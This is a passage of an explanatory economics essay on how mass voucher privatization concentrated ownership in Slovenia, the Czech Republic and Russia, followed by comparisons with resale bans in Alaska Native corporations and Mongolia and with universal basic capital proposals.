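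Citizens who sold their fund shares early did poorly. When the funds joined the stock exchange, their shares opened at 20 to 30 percent of the official value of the funds' assets, which was two or three times the earlier price on the unofficial market, so early sellers got roughly a tenth of the official value.

Part of that value had no company shares behind it, however, because the state had issued more certificates than it had shares to exchange for them. When the program formally ended in 1998, unused certificates made up nearly 60 percent of the funds' holdings. The state gradually found more assets to fill the gap, but until then a large part of many citizens' investment was a claim on assets the state had not yet provided.

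Simoneti and colleagues name company managers, stockbrokers and fund managers as the main winners of the trading that followed.

### Who owned Slovenian companies later

Slovenia declared privatization over in May 1998, according to 4liberty.eu's *Slovenia's Privatisation Failure and Failure to Privatise*, but the first owners were slow to give up their stakes. *From Social to Private Ownership*, which uses official records for 1999 to 2004, found that control of unlisted companies still depended partly on which of the original groups (state funds, private funds, employees or managers) had stayed as large shareholders. Gregoric, Brezigar Masten and Zajc, in *Exploring barriers to Coase*, confirm that ownership continued to concentrate and find that rivalry between these groups influenced how this happened in unlisted companies.

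The state was the most persistent owner. Around 2000, each of its two funds had representatives on more than 100 companies' supervisory boards, and a new government would replace them with its own people. An analysis published by the European Commission (2013) still described state ownership as significant, with companies, banks, insurers and public funds owning parts of each other. It estimated that state ownership contributed one-sixth of the economy's value added.

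That figure doesn't measure how many of the voucher companies the state ended up owning, because Slovenia had kept its utilities out of the program and nationalized its two dominant banks. But it does suggest why the largest owner's share stayed comparatively low in the 1990s. Funds that were slow to sell held some of the shares private buyers might have acquired, and whoever was in government controlled the votes on those shares.

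## Why did ownership concentrate, and did companies gain from it?

Ownership concentrated because a share was usually worth more to a large buyer than to the citizen who held it. Many households needed cash, and small shareholders had no influence over managers who could divert the profits. The reformers had expected large owners to emerge and argued that they would run the companies better. In the Czech Republic, where the evidence is best, foreign owners probably did improve the companies they bought, but most studies find little sign that domestic owners did. Countries that used vouchers may have grown faster. But little of the gain in the companies' value seems to have reached the original voucher holders, because most of them had sold early or left their shares in a fund.

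### Selling for cash

The value of a share that pays 4 a year forever depends on how strongly its owner prefers money now to money later, which economists measure with a *discount rate*. To an investor with a rate of 10 percent, 1.10 next year is worth 1 today. Next year's dividend is worth 4/1.1, the one after that 4/1.1², and so on, and the whole series adds up to 4/0.1, or 40. A family behind on its rent might discount at 40 percent. The first three dividends are then worth 2.86, 2.04 and 1.46 to the family, and the whole series is worth 4/0.4, or 10.

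Any price between 10 and 40 makes both the seller and the buyer better off. At 25, each gains 15. But a sole buyer can offer 11 and keep nearly all of the gain. Many Russian workers were in roughly this seller's position, because their managers obstructed sales to outsiders.

In *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds*, David Ellerman describes how managers could buy shares cheaply from workers who were getting little or no pay. Ellerman worked at the World Bank and wrote as a self-appointed devil's advocate against the usual advice to countries using vouchers. He thought cheap shares ruined managers' incentives. If a manager owns 5 of a company's 100 shares, each worth 1, and works for years to make the company 20 percent more valuable, he gains 1. If he buys ten shares from unpaid workers at 0.3 each, he gains 7 immediately. He also decides which bills the company pays first, so he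 may be able to make the workers more desperate by delaying their wages.

Many people sold early, including 30 percent of the Russians in the June 1994 poll and the Slovenes who accepted about a tenth of the official value for their fund shares. Their reasons are harder to know, because someone who needs money today and someone who never expects a dividend may accept the same low price.

### Why control is worth paying for

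Small shareholders rarely act against a bad manager, even when they would all gain from it. Suppose 10,000 people own equal parts of a company, and a better manager would make it worth 100,000 more. Each would gain 10, which wouldn't cover the cost of organizing the others. Someone with 30 percent would gain 30,000, which might well justify hiring a lawyer.

Control also brings benefits that the owner doesn't have to share, such as jobs for friends or contracts for his other firms. Suppose a company has 100 shares, its future dividends are worth 80, and control is worth 20 to whoever has it. Each share is worth 0.80 to a small holder, but a block of 51 shares is worth 51 × 0.80 + 20 = 60.8, or 1.19 a share. A buyer can offer small holders 1.00 a share for 51 shares, more than the shares are worth to them, and still make 9.8. The owners of the other 49 shares get nothing from the deal.

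The buyer's profit disappears if the law makes him offer everyone the same price. He then pays 100 for all the shares and gets dividends worth 80 and control worth 20. Only someone who could make the company more valuable would still want to buy it. This may partly explain why ownership concentrated more slowly in listed companies in Poland and Slovenia.

The Czech share swaps are probably the clearest sign that owners wanted control itself. A fair swap left the value of a fund's holdings unchanged, so the fund gained only more influence over one company.

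### Taking money out of the company

If an owner with 30 percent of a company diverts $100 from it to a firm of his own, he loses $30 as a shareholder but comes out $70 ahead, at the other shareholders' expense.

When the owner takes money out of the company, he usually loses some of it because he has to sell goods at a bad price, bribe somebody or hide the proceeds abroad. The table shows his net gain from taking out 100 if he receives all of it and if he receives only 60.

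| Owner's stake | Net gain if he receives 100 | Net gain if he receives 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 55 |
| 30% | 70 | 30 |
| 52% | 48 | 8 |
| 70% | 30 | −10 |
| 90% | 10 | −30 |

Self-dealing is profitable for an owner whenever the fraction of the diverted money that reaches him is larger than his stake in the company. The greatest danger therefore comes from people who have control but own very little, such as a Russian director who could count on his workers' votes. But even a majority owner can be tempted. In 1999, the largest owner of a Czech voucher company held 52 percent on average. If 40 percent of the diverted money is wasted, an owner with that stake still gains slightly, because he receives the other 60 percent.

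Self-dealing also speeds up concentration, because small shareholders who expect it will sell for less. If they think managers will take three-quarters of the profit, they expect a share that should pay 4 a year to pay 1. That share is worth 2.5 to the family that discounts at 40 percent and 10 to a patient investor without influence. It is still worth 40 to someone who can stop the diversion, and may be worth more to the person doing the diverting. Russian auction prices in 1993 were so low that buyers seem to have expected something much worse, and the later treatment of outside shareholders at Yukos suggests that their fears were reasonable.

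### What a fund manager gained from doing the job well

Voucher funds were supposed to help by putting a professional manager in charge of a large block of shares. In *Transitional Heresies of a Devil's Advocate*, Ellerman calculated how much a manager would earn by improving a company. A Czech fund could own at most 20 percent of a company, and its management firm typically charged 2 percent of the fund's assets a year. If a manager with the maximum stake raised a company's value by 100, the fund's assets rose by 20 and the annual fee by 0.4, which Ellerman called "the 0.4% solution". If he instead diverted 10 from the company to his own firm, he gained 10 and his annual fee fell by only 0.04.

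Ellerman's calculation slightly understates the manager's reward, because it counts the 0.4 only once and the manager would collect it every year. Over a ten-year contract, at a discount rate of 10 percent, those payments are worth about 2.5 today. That is still very little for years of work, and the manager has to pay his costs out of it. Lifting the 20 percent cap would not have changed much, since even a fund that owned the whole company would have paid its manager only 2 a year.

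Ellerman also considers a fund with a 33 percent stake in a company and a 3 percent fee, whose manager would gain 0.99 for every 100 he added to the company's value. The Polish lead funds held stakes of that size, but their managers' main fee was a fixed sum that did not rise when a company improved. Their bonus in fund shares did reward improvement. A manager who received the whole bonus, 15 percent of the fund, would have gained about 5 for every 100 he added to the value of a company his fund led. That is about five times Ellerman's figure, but other people would still have received about 95 percent of the gain.

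Fund managers also lost little by performing badly. Weiss and Nikitin (1998), in *Performance of Czech Companies by Ownership Structure*, point out that most Czech funds were closed-end. In an open-end fund, investors can hand back their shares for cash, so a bad manager soon has less money to manage. In a closed-end fund, they can only sell to another investor, and the manager keeps the assets and the fee. One large shareholder removed the managers of a fund called Trend, but the fund had almost no assets left by the time the new managers took over. As of July 1998, nobody had attempted another hostile removal.

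Weiss and Nikitin, drawing on a paper from the Czech finance ministry, describe some of the ways managers emptied their funds:

- A manager signed a contract for the fund to deliver securities, deliberately broke it, and had the fund pay a large fine that eventually reached him.
- A fund sold securities to a buyer who could pay over as long as 30 years. The buyer resold them, distributed the money and declared bankruptcy.
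- A fund run by a bank sold everything it owned and left the cash in an account at the bank that paid no interest.

Ellerman doubted that even an honest fund manager could do much for the companies. A typical manager had a minority stake in each of dozens of companies and a background in finance or law instead of industry. He also had no capital to offer them, because the fund had bought its shares with vouchers. If he sold a company to an investor who could fix it, he and his friends would lose their paid seats on its board.

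Ellerman thought it was a mistake to give citizens shares at all, because shareholders get paid last when a company fails, and many of these companies were close to failing. He would have had the state sell companies on credit, mainly to the people who worked in them, and put the installments into something like the pension system. Poland privatized thousands of smaller companies on credit in this way, so such sales were practical. However, citizens would have had to trust later governments to keep collecting the money and paying it out.

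### New shares at a low price

Dilution can give a large owner a majority of a company's shares and also transfer wealth to him from citizen shareholders. Suppose a company is worth 100 and has 100 shares, and an owner of 30 shares has the company sell him another 100 at 0.2 each. He then owns 130 of the 200 shares. The company is now worth 120, or 0.6 per share, so a citizen's 5 shares have fallen in value from 5 to 3.

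The large owner pays 20 for new shares worth 60 and loses 12 on his old ones, so he gains 28 overall. His stake also rises from 30 to 65 percent.

A rule letting every shareholder buy new shares in proportion to those they already hold would protect the citizen. She could buy five more shares for a total of 1 and end up with ten shares worth 6 in total, so she would lose nothing. But she would have to hear about the offer in time and have the cash to accept it, so the rule would give the least protection to the families that most needed money.

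There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the others. The best-known example is from Russia, where Yukos set out to shrink outside shareholders' stakes in its subsidiaries, but nobody seems to have counted how many companies did the same. Weiss and Nikitin report the opposite trick from the Czech Republic, where managers had their funds buy newly issued shares for more than the market price, leaving the funds' members with the loss.

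### What a ban on selling would leave alone

A ban on selling would have kept shares in citizens' hands, at least where buyers couldn't get around it, and made it harder to assemble a controlling block from those shares. But a ban that covered only citizens would still have let funds and other large owners trade blocks with each other, as the Czech funds did.

A ban on selling shares would not have stopped self-dealing, high fund fees or cheap share issues, because none of them requires the citizen to sell anything. It would also force the family that could have sold its share for 25 to keep something worth only 10 to it, and prevent an investor who wants to remove a thieving manager from buying the votes to do it.

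### The reformers' reply

The reformers countered that small shareholders needed a large owner. Suppose reorganizing a company costs 20 and raises its value by 100. An owner with 10 percent of the shares would gain only 10 from paying the 20, so he won't do it. An owner with half the shares would gain 50, or 30 after the cost, and the small shareholders would get the other 50 without paying anything.

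Bennett, Estrin and Urga (2006) also argue, in *Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies*, that the former officials and black-market traders who could have afforded to buy from the state did not necessarily have any talent for running a factory, and would have been hard to remove. Vouchers spread the shares widely enough that better owners could buy them later. They add that once the state no longer owned a company, politicians could stop subsidizing it without taking the blame for what followed.

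This works only if the shares go to the people who would run the company best, and where the law is weak they may not. Suppose a company has 100 shares and two bidders want a block of 51. The better owner would raise the company's dividends to a value of 100 and take nothing for himself, so the block is worth 51 to him. His rival would let the dividends fall to 60 but divert 30 to himself, so the block is worth 51 × 0.60 + 30 = 60.6 to him. The rival wins the block, although the company would produce only 90 under him. If both had to bid for all 100 shares, the better owner could pay up to 100 and the rival only 90. The reformers' argument therefore depends on takeover rules and courts that most voucher countries didn't yet have.

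### Did large owners improve Czech companies?

Researchers have studied the Czech companies most closely, and the early results supported the reformers' case. *Ownership and Corporate Governance* (1997), a World Bank note, used data on more than 700 companies from 1992 to 1995 and found that those with more concentrated ownership were more profitable and had higher market values. It concluded that the program had improved management and that the investment funds deserved much of the credit.

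In *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic*, Claessens and Djankov (1999) studied 706 companies from 1992 to 1997. They found that companies with more concentrated ownership were more profitable and produced more per worker.

Large owners may have picked good companies rather than improved them. Claessens and Djankov thought this was a minor problem, because vouchers had changed the owners quickly and a company's characteristics had only limited influence on who came to own it. Their argument is only partly convincing, because funds chose which companies to bid for and paid more points per share than individuals did. Grosfeld and Hashi later found that Czech owners were more likely to increase their stakes in profitable companies, which would produce the same pattern even if the owners did nothing to improve the companies.

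Claessens and Djankov's own results weakened when they allowed for this. According to Kočenda, the link between concentration and profitability was no longer statistically significant in those estimates, although the link with labor productivity was significant.

Weiss and Nikitin tried to get around the problem by comparing each year's change in performance with the change in ownership during the year before. Suppose a fund's company earns 10 percent on its assets every year, while the return of an industrial firm's company rises from 4 to 6 percent. Comparing profit levels would favor the fund, even though only the industrial firm's company has improved. Weiss and Nikitin found that companies improved when ownership became more concentrated, but only if the large owners were not investment funds. This is what one would expect from the fund managers' incentives, and it suggests that the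 World Bank note was wrong to credit the funds.

Comparing changes doesn't remove the problem entirely, because an investor may buy into a company that he can see is about to improve.

Kočenda studied 722 companies on the Prague exchange from 1996 to 1999. He tested whether nine measures, including profit, sales, assets and bank loans, grew faster when the largest owner's share rose. None clearly did. Operating profit grew an estimated one percentage point faster when the largest owner's share rose by ten points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points slower to 7 points faster. Concentration may still have had an effect that was too small or too irregular to find in three or four years of very noisy accounts.

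Kočenda did find that total assets grew 7.5 percentage points a year more slowly in companies whose largest owner was an investment fund than in those whose largest owner was the state. He ran so many tests that a few results should look significant by chance, but this one is among the strongest, and it also appears for fixed assets such as buildings and machines. The funds may have been draining the companies or refusing to invest in them. They may also have been sensibly getting rid of useless communist-era plant, although one would then hope to see profits improve, and they didn't clearly do so. Kočenda says he can't fully separate owners' effect on performance from their ability to predict it.

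In most of these studies, companies performed better under foreign owners. Kočenda and Svejnar's *Ownership and Firm Performance after Large-Scale Privatization* covered nearly all the medium and large companies in the Czech program. Companies with a concentrated foreign owner increased their sales and profits. Those with domestic private owners cut sales and labor costs but did not become more profitable, and overall they performed no better than companies the state still owned. The study did find, however, that concentrated ownership was associated with better performance.

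Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar (2004), in *Ownership, Control and Corporate Performance After Large-Scale Privatization*, used changes together with instrumental variables. This method relies on something that influenced who got a company but had no other connection to how the company later performed, so it can stand in for random assignment of owners. They found that few types of private owner improved performance. Studies disagree even about foreign owners. Kočenda (2003), in *Performance of Czech voucher-privatized firms*, describes their effect as limited.

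Reviews of the literature haven't settled the matter. Bennett and colleagues summarize one from 2002 by Djankov and Murrell, who combined 37 studies from across the region. Privatization improved companies in Central and Eastern Europe but not in the former Soviet Union, and the reviewers blamed weaker institutions there and the dominance of insiders. Many of the studies were small surveys that could not rule out that governments had privatized the better companies first. Iwasaki and Kočenda (2017) gave their review of the Czech evidence the subtitle "Even meta-analysis can't make us perfectly sure". (A meta-analysis combines the estimates of many studies.)

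Most likely, foreign owners helped companies, domestic owners on average did not help much, and funds were no better than the state and possibly worse. Who the large owner is matters a great deal, and the size of the largest owner's share alone doesn't tell us who that is.

### Did voucher countries grow faster?

Bennett and colleagues asked the question for whole economies. They took 23 formerly communist countries from 1990 to 2003 and sorted them by the main method each had used to privatize:

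- sales to outsiders
- mass privatization
- a mixed group, which included sales to managers and workers and the return of companies to former owners

They then related each country's annual growth to its privatization method, after allowing for changes in its capital stock, workforce and people's skills. Countries that had mainly used mass privatization grew faster. The other methods had no significant effect.

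This result is surprising given how badly many of the programs went. But the finding about mass privatization appears in all three versions of the paper, and Bennett and colleagues tried many alternative specifications, so it isn't easy to dismiss. Other results did change between versions. For example, stock market development also had a significant positive effect in an earlier version, *Privatization Methods and Economic Growth in Transition Economies*, but not in the journal version (Bennett, Estrin and Urga, 2007).

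The larger weakness is the small sample of 23 countries. Each country gets a single label for its privatization method, although all of them used several. Governments that gave companies away quickly may also have differed in many other ways, such as how early they freed prices, how far output had collapsed, or how close they were to Western markets. Using annual figures adds observations without adding any countries that chose vouchers.

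The study also doesn't show why vouchers would have helped. In 2006, Bennett and colleagues suggested that both how quickly the state gave up the companies and how ownership later changed may have mattered. In 2007 they speculated that speed may have been the reason. If it was, the growth is not evidence that large owners were good for companies, and the company studies give no strong reason to think they were.

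### Did the gains reach the people who had held the vouchers?

The answer seems to be mostly no, but none of these studies tracks the citizens, so it has to be inferred from what happened to their shares.

People who sold early for cash benefited from later improvements only if the sale price already reflected them, which it rarely did. A Russian who sold a voucher for $14 in June 1994 got nothing from the stock market boom after 1999.

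Czechs who had stayed in a fund had only a weak claim on the companies. Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of a company whose value rises by 100. The fund's assets rise by 20, but if its own shares trade at an 80 percent discount to those assets, the worst in the Czech range, their total market value rises by only 4. Dividends didn't make up the difference. Ellerman quotes a 1997 assessment that profits and dividends had been "an insignificant source of fund income". Weiss and Nikitin write that a typical Czech had a large part of his savings in these funds, so the thefts caused hardship. In opinion polls, large majorities of Czechs said the program had been a way to enrich a few people at everyone else's expense.

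Czechs who bid for shares themselves and kept them owned part of any improvement in their companies. But they were small shareholders in companies that increasingly had a majority owner, and whether they received any of the money depended on that owner's honesty.

The best route for citizens was probably a competitive sale to a buyer who could improve the company, because such a buyer pays for some of the improvement in advance. Polish funds that sold more of their companies to foreigners had higher share prices. Even so, the price of a set of Polish fund shares fell by more than half between 1997 and 2000.

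If Bennett and colleagues are right about growth, citizens may have gained more from vouchers as workers, pensioners and taxpayers than as shareholders. They would have received those gains through wages and public spending, whether or not they kept their shares.

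## Do limits on selling keep shares with the people who received them?

Limits on selling can keep shares with the original recipients and their families for decades. Alaska Natives cannot sell the shares they received in a 1971 land settlement, and no outside investor has bought control of their regional corporations. In British Columbia and Britain, small shareholders could sell freely, and many British buyers did so quickly even though nobody was cheating them. But Alaska's ban left out people born too late to receive shares, tied each family to one or two companies, and gave shareholders no way to leave a badly run one. Universal basic capital could reduce inequality without a ban on selling if citizens kept receiving new holdings.

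### Where people were free to sell

In August 1979, British Columbia offered its residents free shares in the British Columbia Resources Investment Corporation. The company took over investments that the previous government had bought from private owners, according to Durrant's *Premier Bennett's big BCRIC handout*, a 1979 newspaper article. Each person got five shares, then worth five to six dollars apiece, according to the Columbia Basin Institute of Regional History's *The Provincial Brick* (2022). BCBusiness' *1970s* quotes Premier Bill Bennett as hoping that owning shares would encourage people to buy more.

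The free shares gave people income rights but no votes. They were issued as bearer certificates, which belong to whoever holds them. The province's statute, *Resource Investment Corporation* (1979), did not count bearer certificates as voting shares. When an opposition member of the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia argued for giving every holder a vote, the minister replied that this would be administratively impractical.

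Roughly two million people took the shares. The price rose to about $9 in 1980, the year the company bought a large coal producer, then fell to around a dollar as the coal market slumped. A person who sold all five shares at the peak got about $45, while someone who held on ended up with shares worth about $5. The loss looks like the result of an ordinary business failure rather than the kind of theft the Harvard shareholders suffered. Bearer certificates leave no record of their owners, so it is hard to know how many of the first recipients kept theirs.

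Britain sold its state companies in the 1980s instead of giving them away, but it priced many of them low to attract small buyers. About two million people bought shares in British Telecom in 1984. They paid a first installment of 50 pence a share and could sell for about 93 pence by the end of the first day of trading. Many buyers sold quickly. British Aerospace, which the government began selling in 1981, went from about 158,000 shareholders to 27,000 within a year.

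The number of British shareholders roughly tripled over the decade, but the portion of the stock market owned by individuals fell from about 28 percent in 1981 to 20 percent in 1990, according to official surveys. Pension funds and insurers held most of the rest, so many households still had an indirect stake. Most people who sold had made a fair profit, which they could save or spend. But a government that wants every household to keep its own shares needs more than good securities law.

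### Alaska's ban

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 gave Alaska Natives about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion in exchange for ending their claims to the rest of the land. Congress put this wealth into 12 regional corporations, about 200 village corporations, and a thirteenth regional corporation for Alaska Natives who lived outside the state. Each person who enrolled generally got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and villagers got another 100 in their village corporation, according to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

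The act banned sales for 20 years, until the end of 1991. Shareholders also cannot pledge their shares for a loan or lose them to creditors, even in bankruptcy, according to the law article *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*. They can leave shares to their heirs or give them to close family.

As 1991 approached, Alaska Native leaders pushed to extend the ban on selling shares. A Senate committee agreed that many shareholders still had too little experience with companies to sell without risking Native ownership of the corporations. In February 1988 the U.S. Congress extended the ban indefinitely, but let shareholders vote to end it at their own corporation.

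Such a vote is hard to win because it takes a majority of all the corporation's votes, not just those cast. If 60 percent of the votes are cast, 83 percent of those must be in favor. The U.S. Code's *Title 43* generally lets a board propose ending the ban once every five years, or every two years if shareholders petition for it. Admitting new shareholders takes only a majority of the votes present at the meeting.

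As of December 2012, no regional corporation had voted to lift the ban, and none appears to have done so since. This doesn't prove that few people want to sell, because a shareholder who needs money can't sell unless the corporation lifts the ban, and directors have a reason to keep it, since it protects them from a takeover. But people who would like to sell may also have good reason to vote for a ban, because everyone's sales together could transfer the ancestral land to outsiders, even though one person's sale would barely affect who owns it.

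Because nobody could buy shares, no large owner could emerge. Ahtna, the smallest of the 12, had 1,074 original shareholders, so each started with about 0.09 percent. Someone might inherit shares from several relatives, but nobody could assemble a majority that way.

The settlement act, *P.L. 92–203*, also separates income from control. If a person who is neither a Native nor a descendant of one inherits shares, that person receives dividends but cannot vote. The vote returns if the shares later pass to a Native or a descendant. Some corporations could have chosen a procedure that gave dissenting shareholders sellable shares, which also would have carried no vote when outsiders held them. For those shares, the law treats anyone who uses a proxy or trust to evade the rule as the owner. Slovenian buyers took control of companies through proxies because their law at first had no such provision.

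### People born too late

Only people alive on December 18, 1971 could enroll. Anyone born later had to wait for a relative to give or leave them shares. Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes a man with just ten shares in his village corporation, inherited from his mother. Holdings also shrank as families divided them. In the Bristol Bay corporation, most shareholders had 60 to 70 shares in the 1980s and 1990s, while the average is now about 45, according to White's *A Tradition of Belonging*.

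Since 1988, a corporation's shareholders have been able to vote to issue new shares to people born after the cutoff. Many hesitated because the same profit would be divided among more shares. Five regional corporations had issued such shares by 2012, including three of the seven in this table, which uses GAO's figures.

| Regional corporation | Dividend on 100 shares, 2010 | Original shareholders | Shareholders, 2011–12 | New shares for people born later |
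|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Slope | $6,426 | 3,738 | 11,090 | Yes |
| Chugach | $4,192 | 1,908 | 2,520 | No |
| Cook Inlet | $3,542 | 6,264 | 7,986 | No |
| NANA | $1,400 | 4,828 | 12,923 | Yes |
| Bristol Bay | $1,380 | 5,401 | 8,660 | No |
| Doyon | $421 | 9,061 | 18,536 | Yes |
| Bering Straits | $235 | 6,333 | 6,455 | No |

Arctic Slope had nearly tripled its number of shareholders and still paid the highest dividend. This doesn't show that adding shareholders costs nothing, because a rich corporation can more easily afford them and the newer classes of shares may pay a different dividend.

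Attitudes have since changed. In October 2025 Bristol Bay's shareholders voted to admit descendants, as KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025) reports. Bering Straits did the same that month and will give many descendants 50 voting shares each, according to Bering Straits Native Corporation's *2025 Annual Meeting Election Results* (2025). Nine of the 12 regional corporations now offer shares to descendants. Bristol Bay expects about 12,000 people to be eligible, which matches its current number of shareholders, but about two-thirds of those eligible already have some inherited or gifted shares.

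The new shares usually return to the corporation when their owner dies, so they cannot accumulate in families with few children, and the corporation can give shares to the next generation. Reaching this point took half a century, largely because existing shareholders decided whether to admit people without shares.

### Managers whose shareholders can't leave

A shareholder who can't sell can vote, complain or sue, and in Alaska none of these has worked especially well. GAO examined the regional corporations' elections from 2001 to 2011. Where the board endorsed a list of candidates, those candidates won most of the seats, and elsewhere incumbents usually won. The corporations often paid the campaign costs of the candidates on the list, while an independent might have to spend thousands of dollars on mailings. Shareholders also lost nearly all of the decided or settled lawsuits that GAO found.

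The shareholders have some power. At most of the corporations, roughly half or fewer of the directors from 2001 were still serving in 2011. One corporation's 2008 survey found that 67 percent of respondents felt positively about it, but response rates to such surveys were often low. GAO wanted to run its own survey but couldn't because the corporations declined to provide their shareholder lists.

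Colt (2001), in *Alaska Natives and the "New Harpoon"*, calculated that the 12 corporations together lost 80 percent of their original cash endowment in direct business operations between 1973 and 1993. Colt found that jobs for shareholders mattered much at only three of them, so giving up profit to create jobs does not explain the losses at the others.

Critics, including Colt, argue that the ban gives managers more freedom to pursue their own aims. Without a market, no share price falls when managers do badly, and no investor can buy the company and replace them. The argument is plausible, but the losses don't prove it, because the companies were new and many were in remote places with few roads. In Russia and the Czech Republic, where shares could be sold freely, the market disciplined few managers.

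The corporations later recovered with a great deal of help from Congress, and by 2010 their combined revenue was almost $8.2 billion. In the 1980s Congress let them sell their tax losses to profitable companies. Eleven of them earned about $425 million this way, more than Colt's estimate of what they had lost. Congress also gave them privileged access to federal contracts. Citizens holding shares in a country's largest companies could not count on a rescue like this.

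Dividends depended heavily on which corporation a person belonged to. From 2001 to 2010, a holder of 100 shares typically received $3,400 to $10,000, but totals ranged from $550 to about $60,000. The differences would presumably have been larger without a rule that makes each regional corporation share 70 percent of its timber and mineral revenue among all 12.

The thirteenth corporation got no land and no part of that revenue, and it has been largely insolvent since 2007. The ban on selling did leave the shares with their owners, but according to a shareholder who kept the corporation's records, it paid dividends only twice, for a total of $61 on 100 shares.

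Outside checks on managers are weak too. The regional corporations are exempt from federal securities law, partly because Congress thought shareholders who couldn't sell didn't need its protection. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, a recent Alaska law also exempts many smaller village corporations from filing their annual reports and voting materials with the state. These exemptions seem backwards, because shareholders who can't sell have a greater need for good information when they vote.

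### Mongolia's coal shares

In 2011 Mongolia's government promised every citizen 536 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company with rights to a huge coal deposit. According to *Altankhuyag* (2011), a newspaper report, citizens would not be able to sell until the company had its roads, railways, power supply and processing plant, and until exports and the share price had settled. The Moscow Times (2011) valued each citizen's shares at about $300 and quoted a herder who hoped people would use them to plant vegetables or start small businesses, which would have required cash that they could not yet raise by selling the shares.

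The following year the government doubled the gift to 1,072 shares, which it valued at about a million tugrik, or $800. Shortly before a parliamentary election, it offered to buy the shares for that amount from people who didn't want to wait for a stock market listing, according to Tokyo Weekender.

It isn't clear how many people took the cash. Giving everyone 1,072 shares would have taken 20 percent of the company, but GoGo Mongolia's *Earnings per share of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi stands at MNT 48* puts the citizens' stake at 14.75 percent, possibly because about a quarter of them chose cash.

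Those who kept their shares waited years for a return, because the company ran at a loss until 2017. It later became very profitable. For 2023 it paid 285,000 tugrik per person before tax, according to AKIpress' *Citizens of Mongolia to receive Erdenes Tavantolgoi 2023 dividend in April* (2024), and the Mongolian Stock Exchange (2025) reports the same amount for 2024. At that rate, dividends add up to the million tugrik in three and a half years. Matching its 2012 dollar value takes about ten years, because the tugrik has since lost well over half its value against the dollar and each payment is worth about $80.

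The journalist Od argues in *Shares are of real value only when they can be traded* that dividends alone don't make the shares valuable. This goes too far, because dividends are real money, but without a market citizens cannot tell whether the government's price is fair. Politicians also used the shares to make offers before elections, first a buyback and later dividends.

In February 2025, citizens could vote on what to do with their dividend. Of the first 256,000 to respond, 243,000 wanted cash and 12,000 chose a savings fund, according to GoGo Mongolia (2025). These early respondents may not be typical, but many would probably also sell their shares if they could.

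### Roemer's coupons

A more elaborate scheme would let people trade shares without letting the rich buy out the poor. The economist John Roemer proposed it in *A Future for Socialism* (1994), and Growiec and colleagues mention it as a forerunner of universal basic capital. It works roughly like this:

1. The state gives every adult the same number of coupons, a special currency that nobody can buy from another citizen with money.
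2. Citizens spend their coupons on shares in investment funds, and the funds spend them on shares in companies.
3. Companies pay dividends in ordinary money, which reach citizens through the funds.
4. A citizen can sell fund shares, but only for coupons, and can use these to buy into another fund.
5. When a citizen dies, the holding goes back to the state, which gives new adults their own coupons.

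Czech voucher points were similar in that people could use them only to bid for shares, but people could then sell those shares freely for crowns. Roemer's coupons would stay separate from money permanently.

Roemer's coupon design fixes two of the problems in Alaska. People can spread their holdings over many companies and leave a bad fund, and everyone can see from falling coupon prices that a company is doing badly. Roemer also wanted banks to monitor the managers, since citizens with small stakes would not.

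No country has tried it, and it has weak points. Because holdings disappear at death, older people would gain most from a fund that pays out as much as possible now, even if that runs down its companies. A fund manager could still divert money to a private firm. And a citizen with a hospital bill couldn't pay it with coupons.

### What a ban costs people who need money

A ban on selling shares prevents a family from selling them even when it urgently needs cash. Alaska Native corporations ease this problem with scholarships, funeral assistance and payments to the elderly, but in most emergencies a family needs money before the next dividend.

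People in financial trouble may instead informally promise their dividends to a lender. If a holder who gets $400 a year signs over the next three payments in return for $600 today, the implied interest rate is about 45 percent a year. The lender charges a lot partly because no court will enforce the deal, so a ban on selling meant to protect poor people can make their borrowing more expensive. In Slovenia, buyers readily got around a temporary ban by signing contracts for later delivery of shares. Current proposals for AI shares that include a lock-up period would face the same problem.

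One remedy would be to let citizens sell their shares back to the scheme in an emergency, at a price set by an independent body. The shares would then go to the next citizen instead of a rich investor. Mongolia let citizens sell shares back, but politicians set the price.

### Does universal basic capital need a ban?

For a single grant of shares, Growiec and colleagues are largely right that the effect on inequality would not last if people could transfer or accumulate their holdings. Even if just 5 percent of the remaining holders sold their shares each year, only 36 percent of the original recipients would still have theirs after 20 years.

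A person who sells at a fair price and puts the money into a house or another fund is as rich as before. The danger is that the seller spends the money. That would be much more serious in an economy without wages, because the seller would have no other income. This is the best argument for a ban on selling, and it is stronger for universal basic capital than it was for vouchers.

The state could protect the income in other ways. It could give citizens new shares every year, so that anyone who sold would soon have capital again, although this would cost more and someone would have to supply the shares. Or it could keep the assets in a common fund and pay residents dividends, as Alaska does with its Permanent Fund, so that they have no shares to sell.

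A ban on selling also protects only the capital in the scheme. If the US government took a fifth of every household's stocks and divided it equally among all households, the top tenth of households would still own 72 percent of the stocks, down from 88 percent.

The rule against accumulating could even reduce the part of all capital that citizens own, if it prevents the scheme from reinvesting returns. Growiec and colleagues expect universal basic capital to grow automatically with the total capital stock, but for that the scheme would have to reinvest some of its income for everyone equally, or claim a fixed part of each new company and each new issue of shares. Suppose instead that citizens' holdings start at 20 percent of all capital and pay out their entire return, while other owners earn 10 percent a year and reinvest half. After 30 years the citizens' part would fall to about 5 percent,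 even if nobody sold a share.

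## Do publicly held funds keep the gains shared?

Alaska and Norway have kept large fortunes in common ownership for decades through public funds, in which no citizen holds a share to sell. The weak point is the payout, because politicians decide it. Alaska's constitution protects the money in its fund, which is still there, but only an ordinary law protects the yearly dividend. Since 2016, politicians have mostly paid far less than that law prescribes. Bolivia put citizens' shares in a fund that promised more than it earned. Ten years later, the state had taken back most of the shares, although it kept paying the pension they had financed.

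### What a common fund changes

A *public wealth fund* owns assets on behalf of the state or of citizens jointly, and distributes its returns as dividends or uses them to fund public services. OpenAI and US Senator Bernie Sanders have each proposed a fund that would hold stakes in AI companies.

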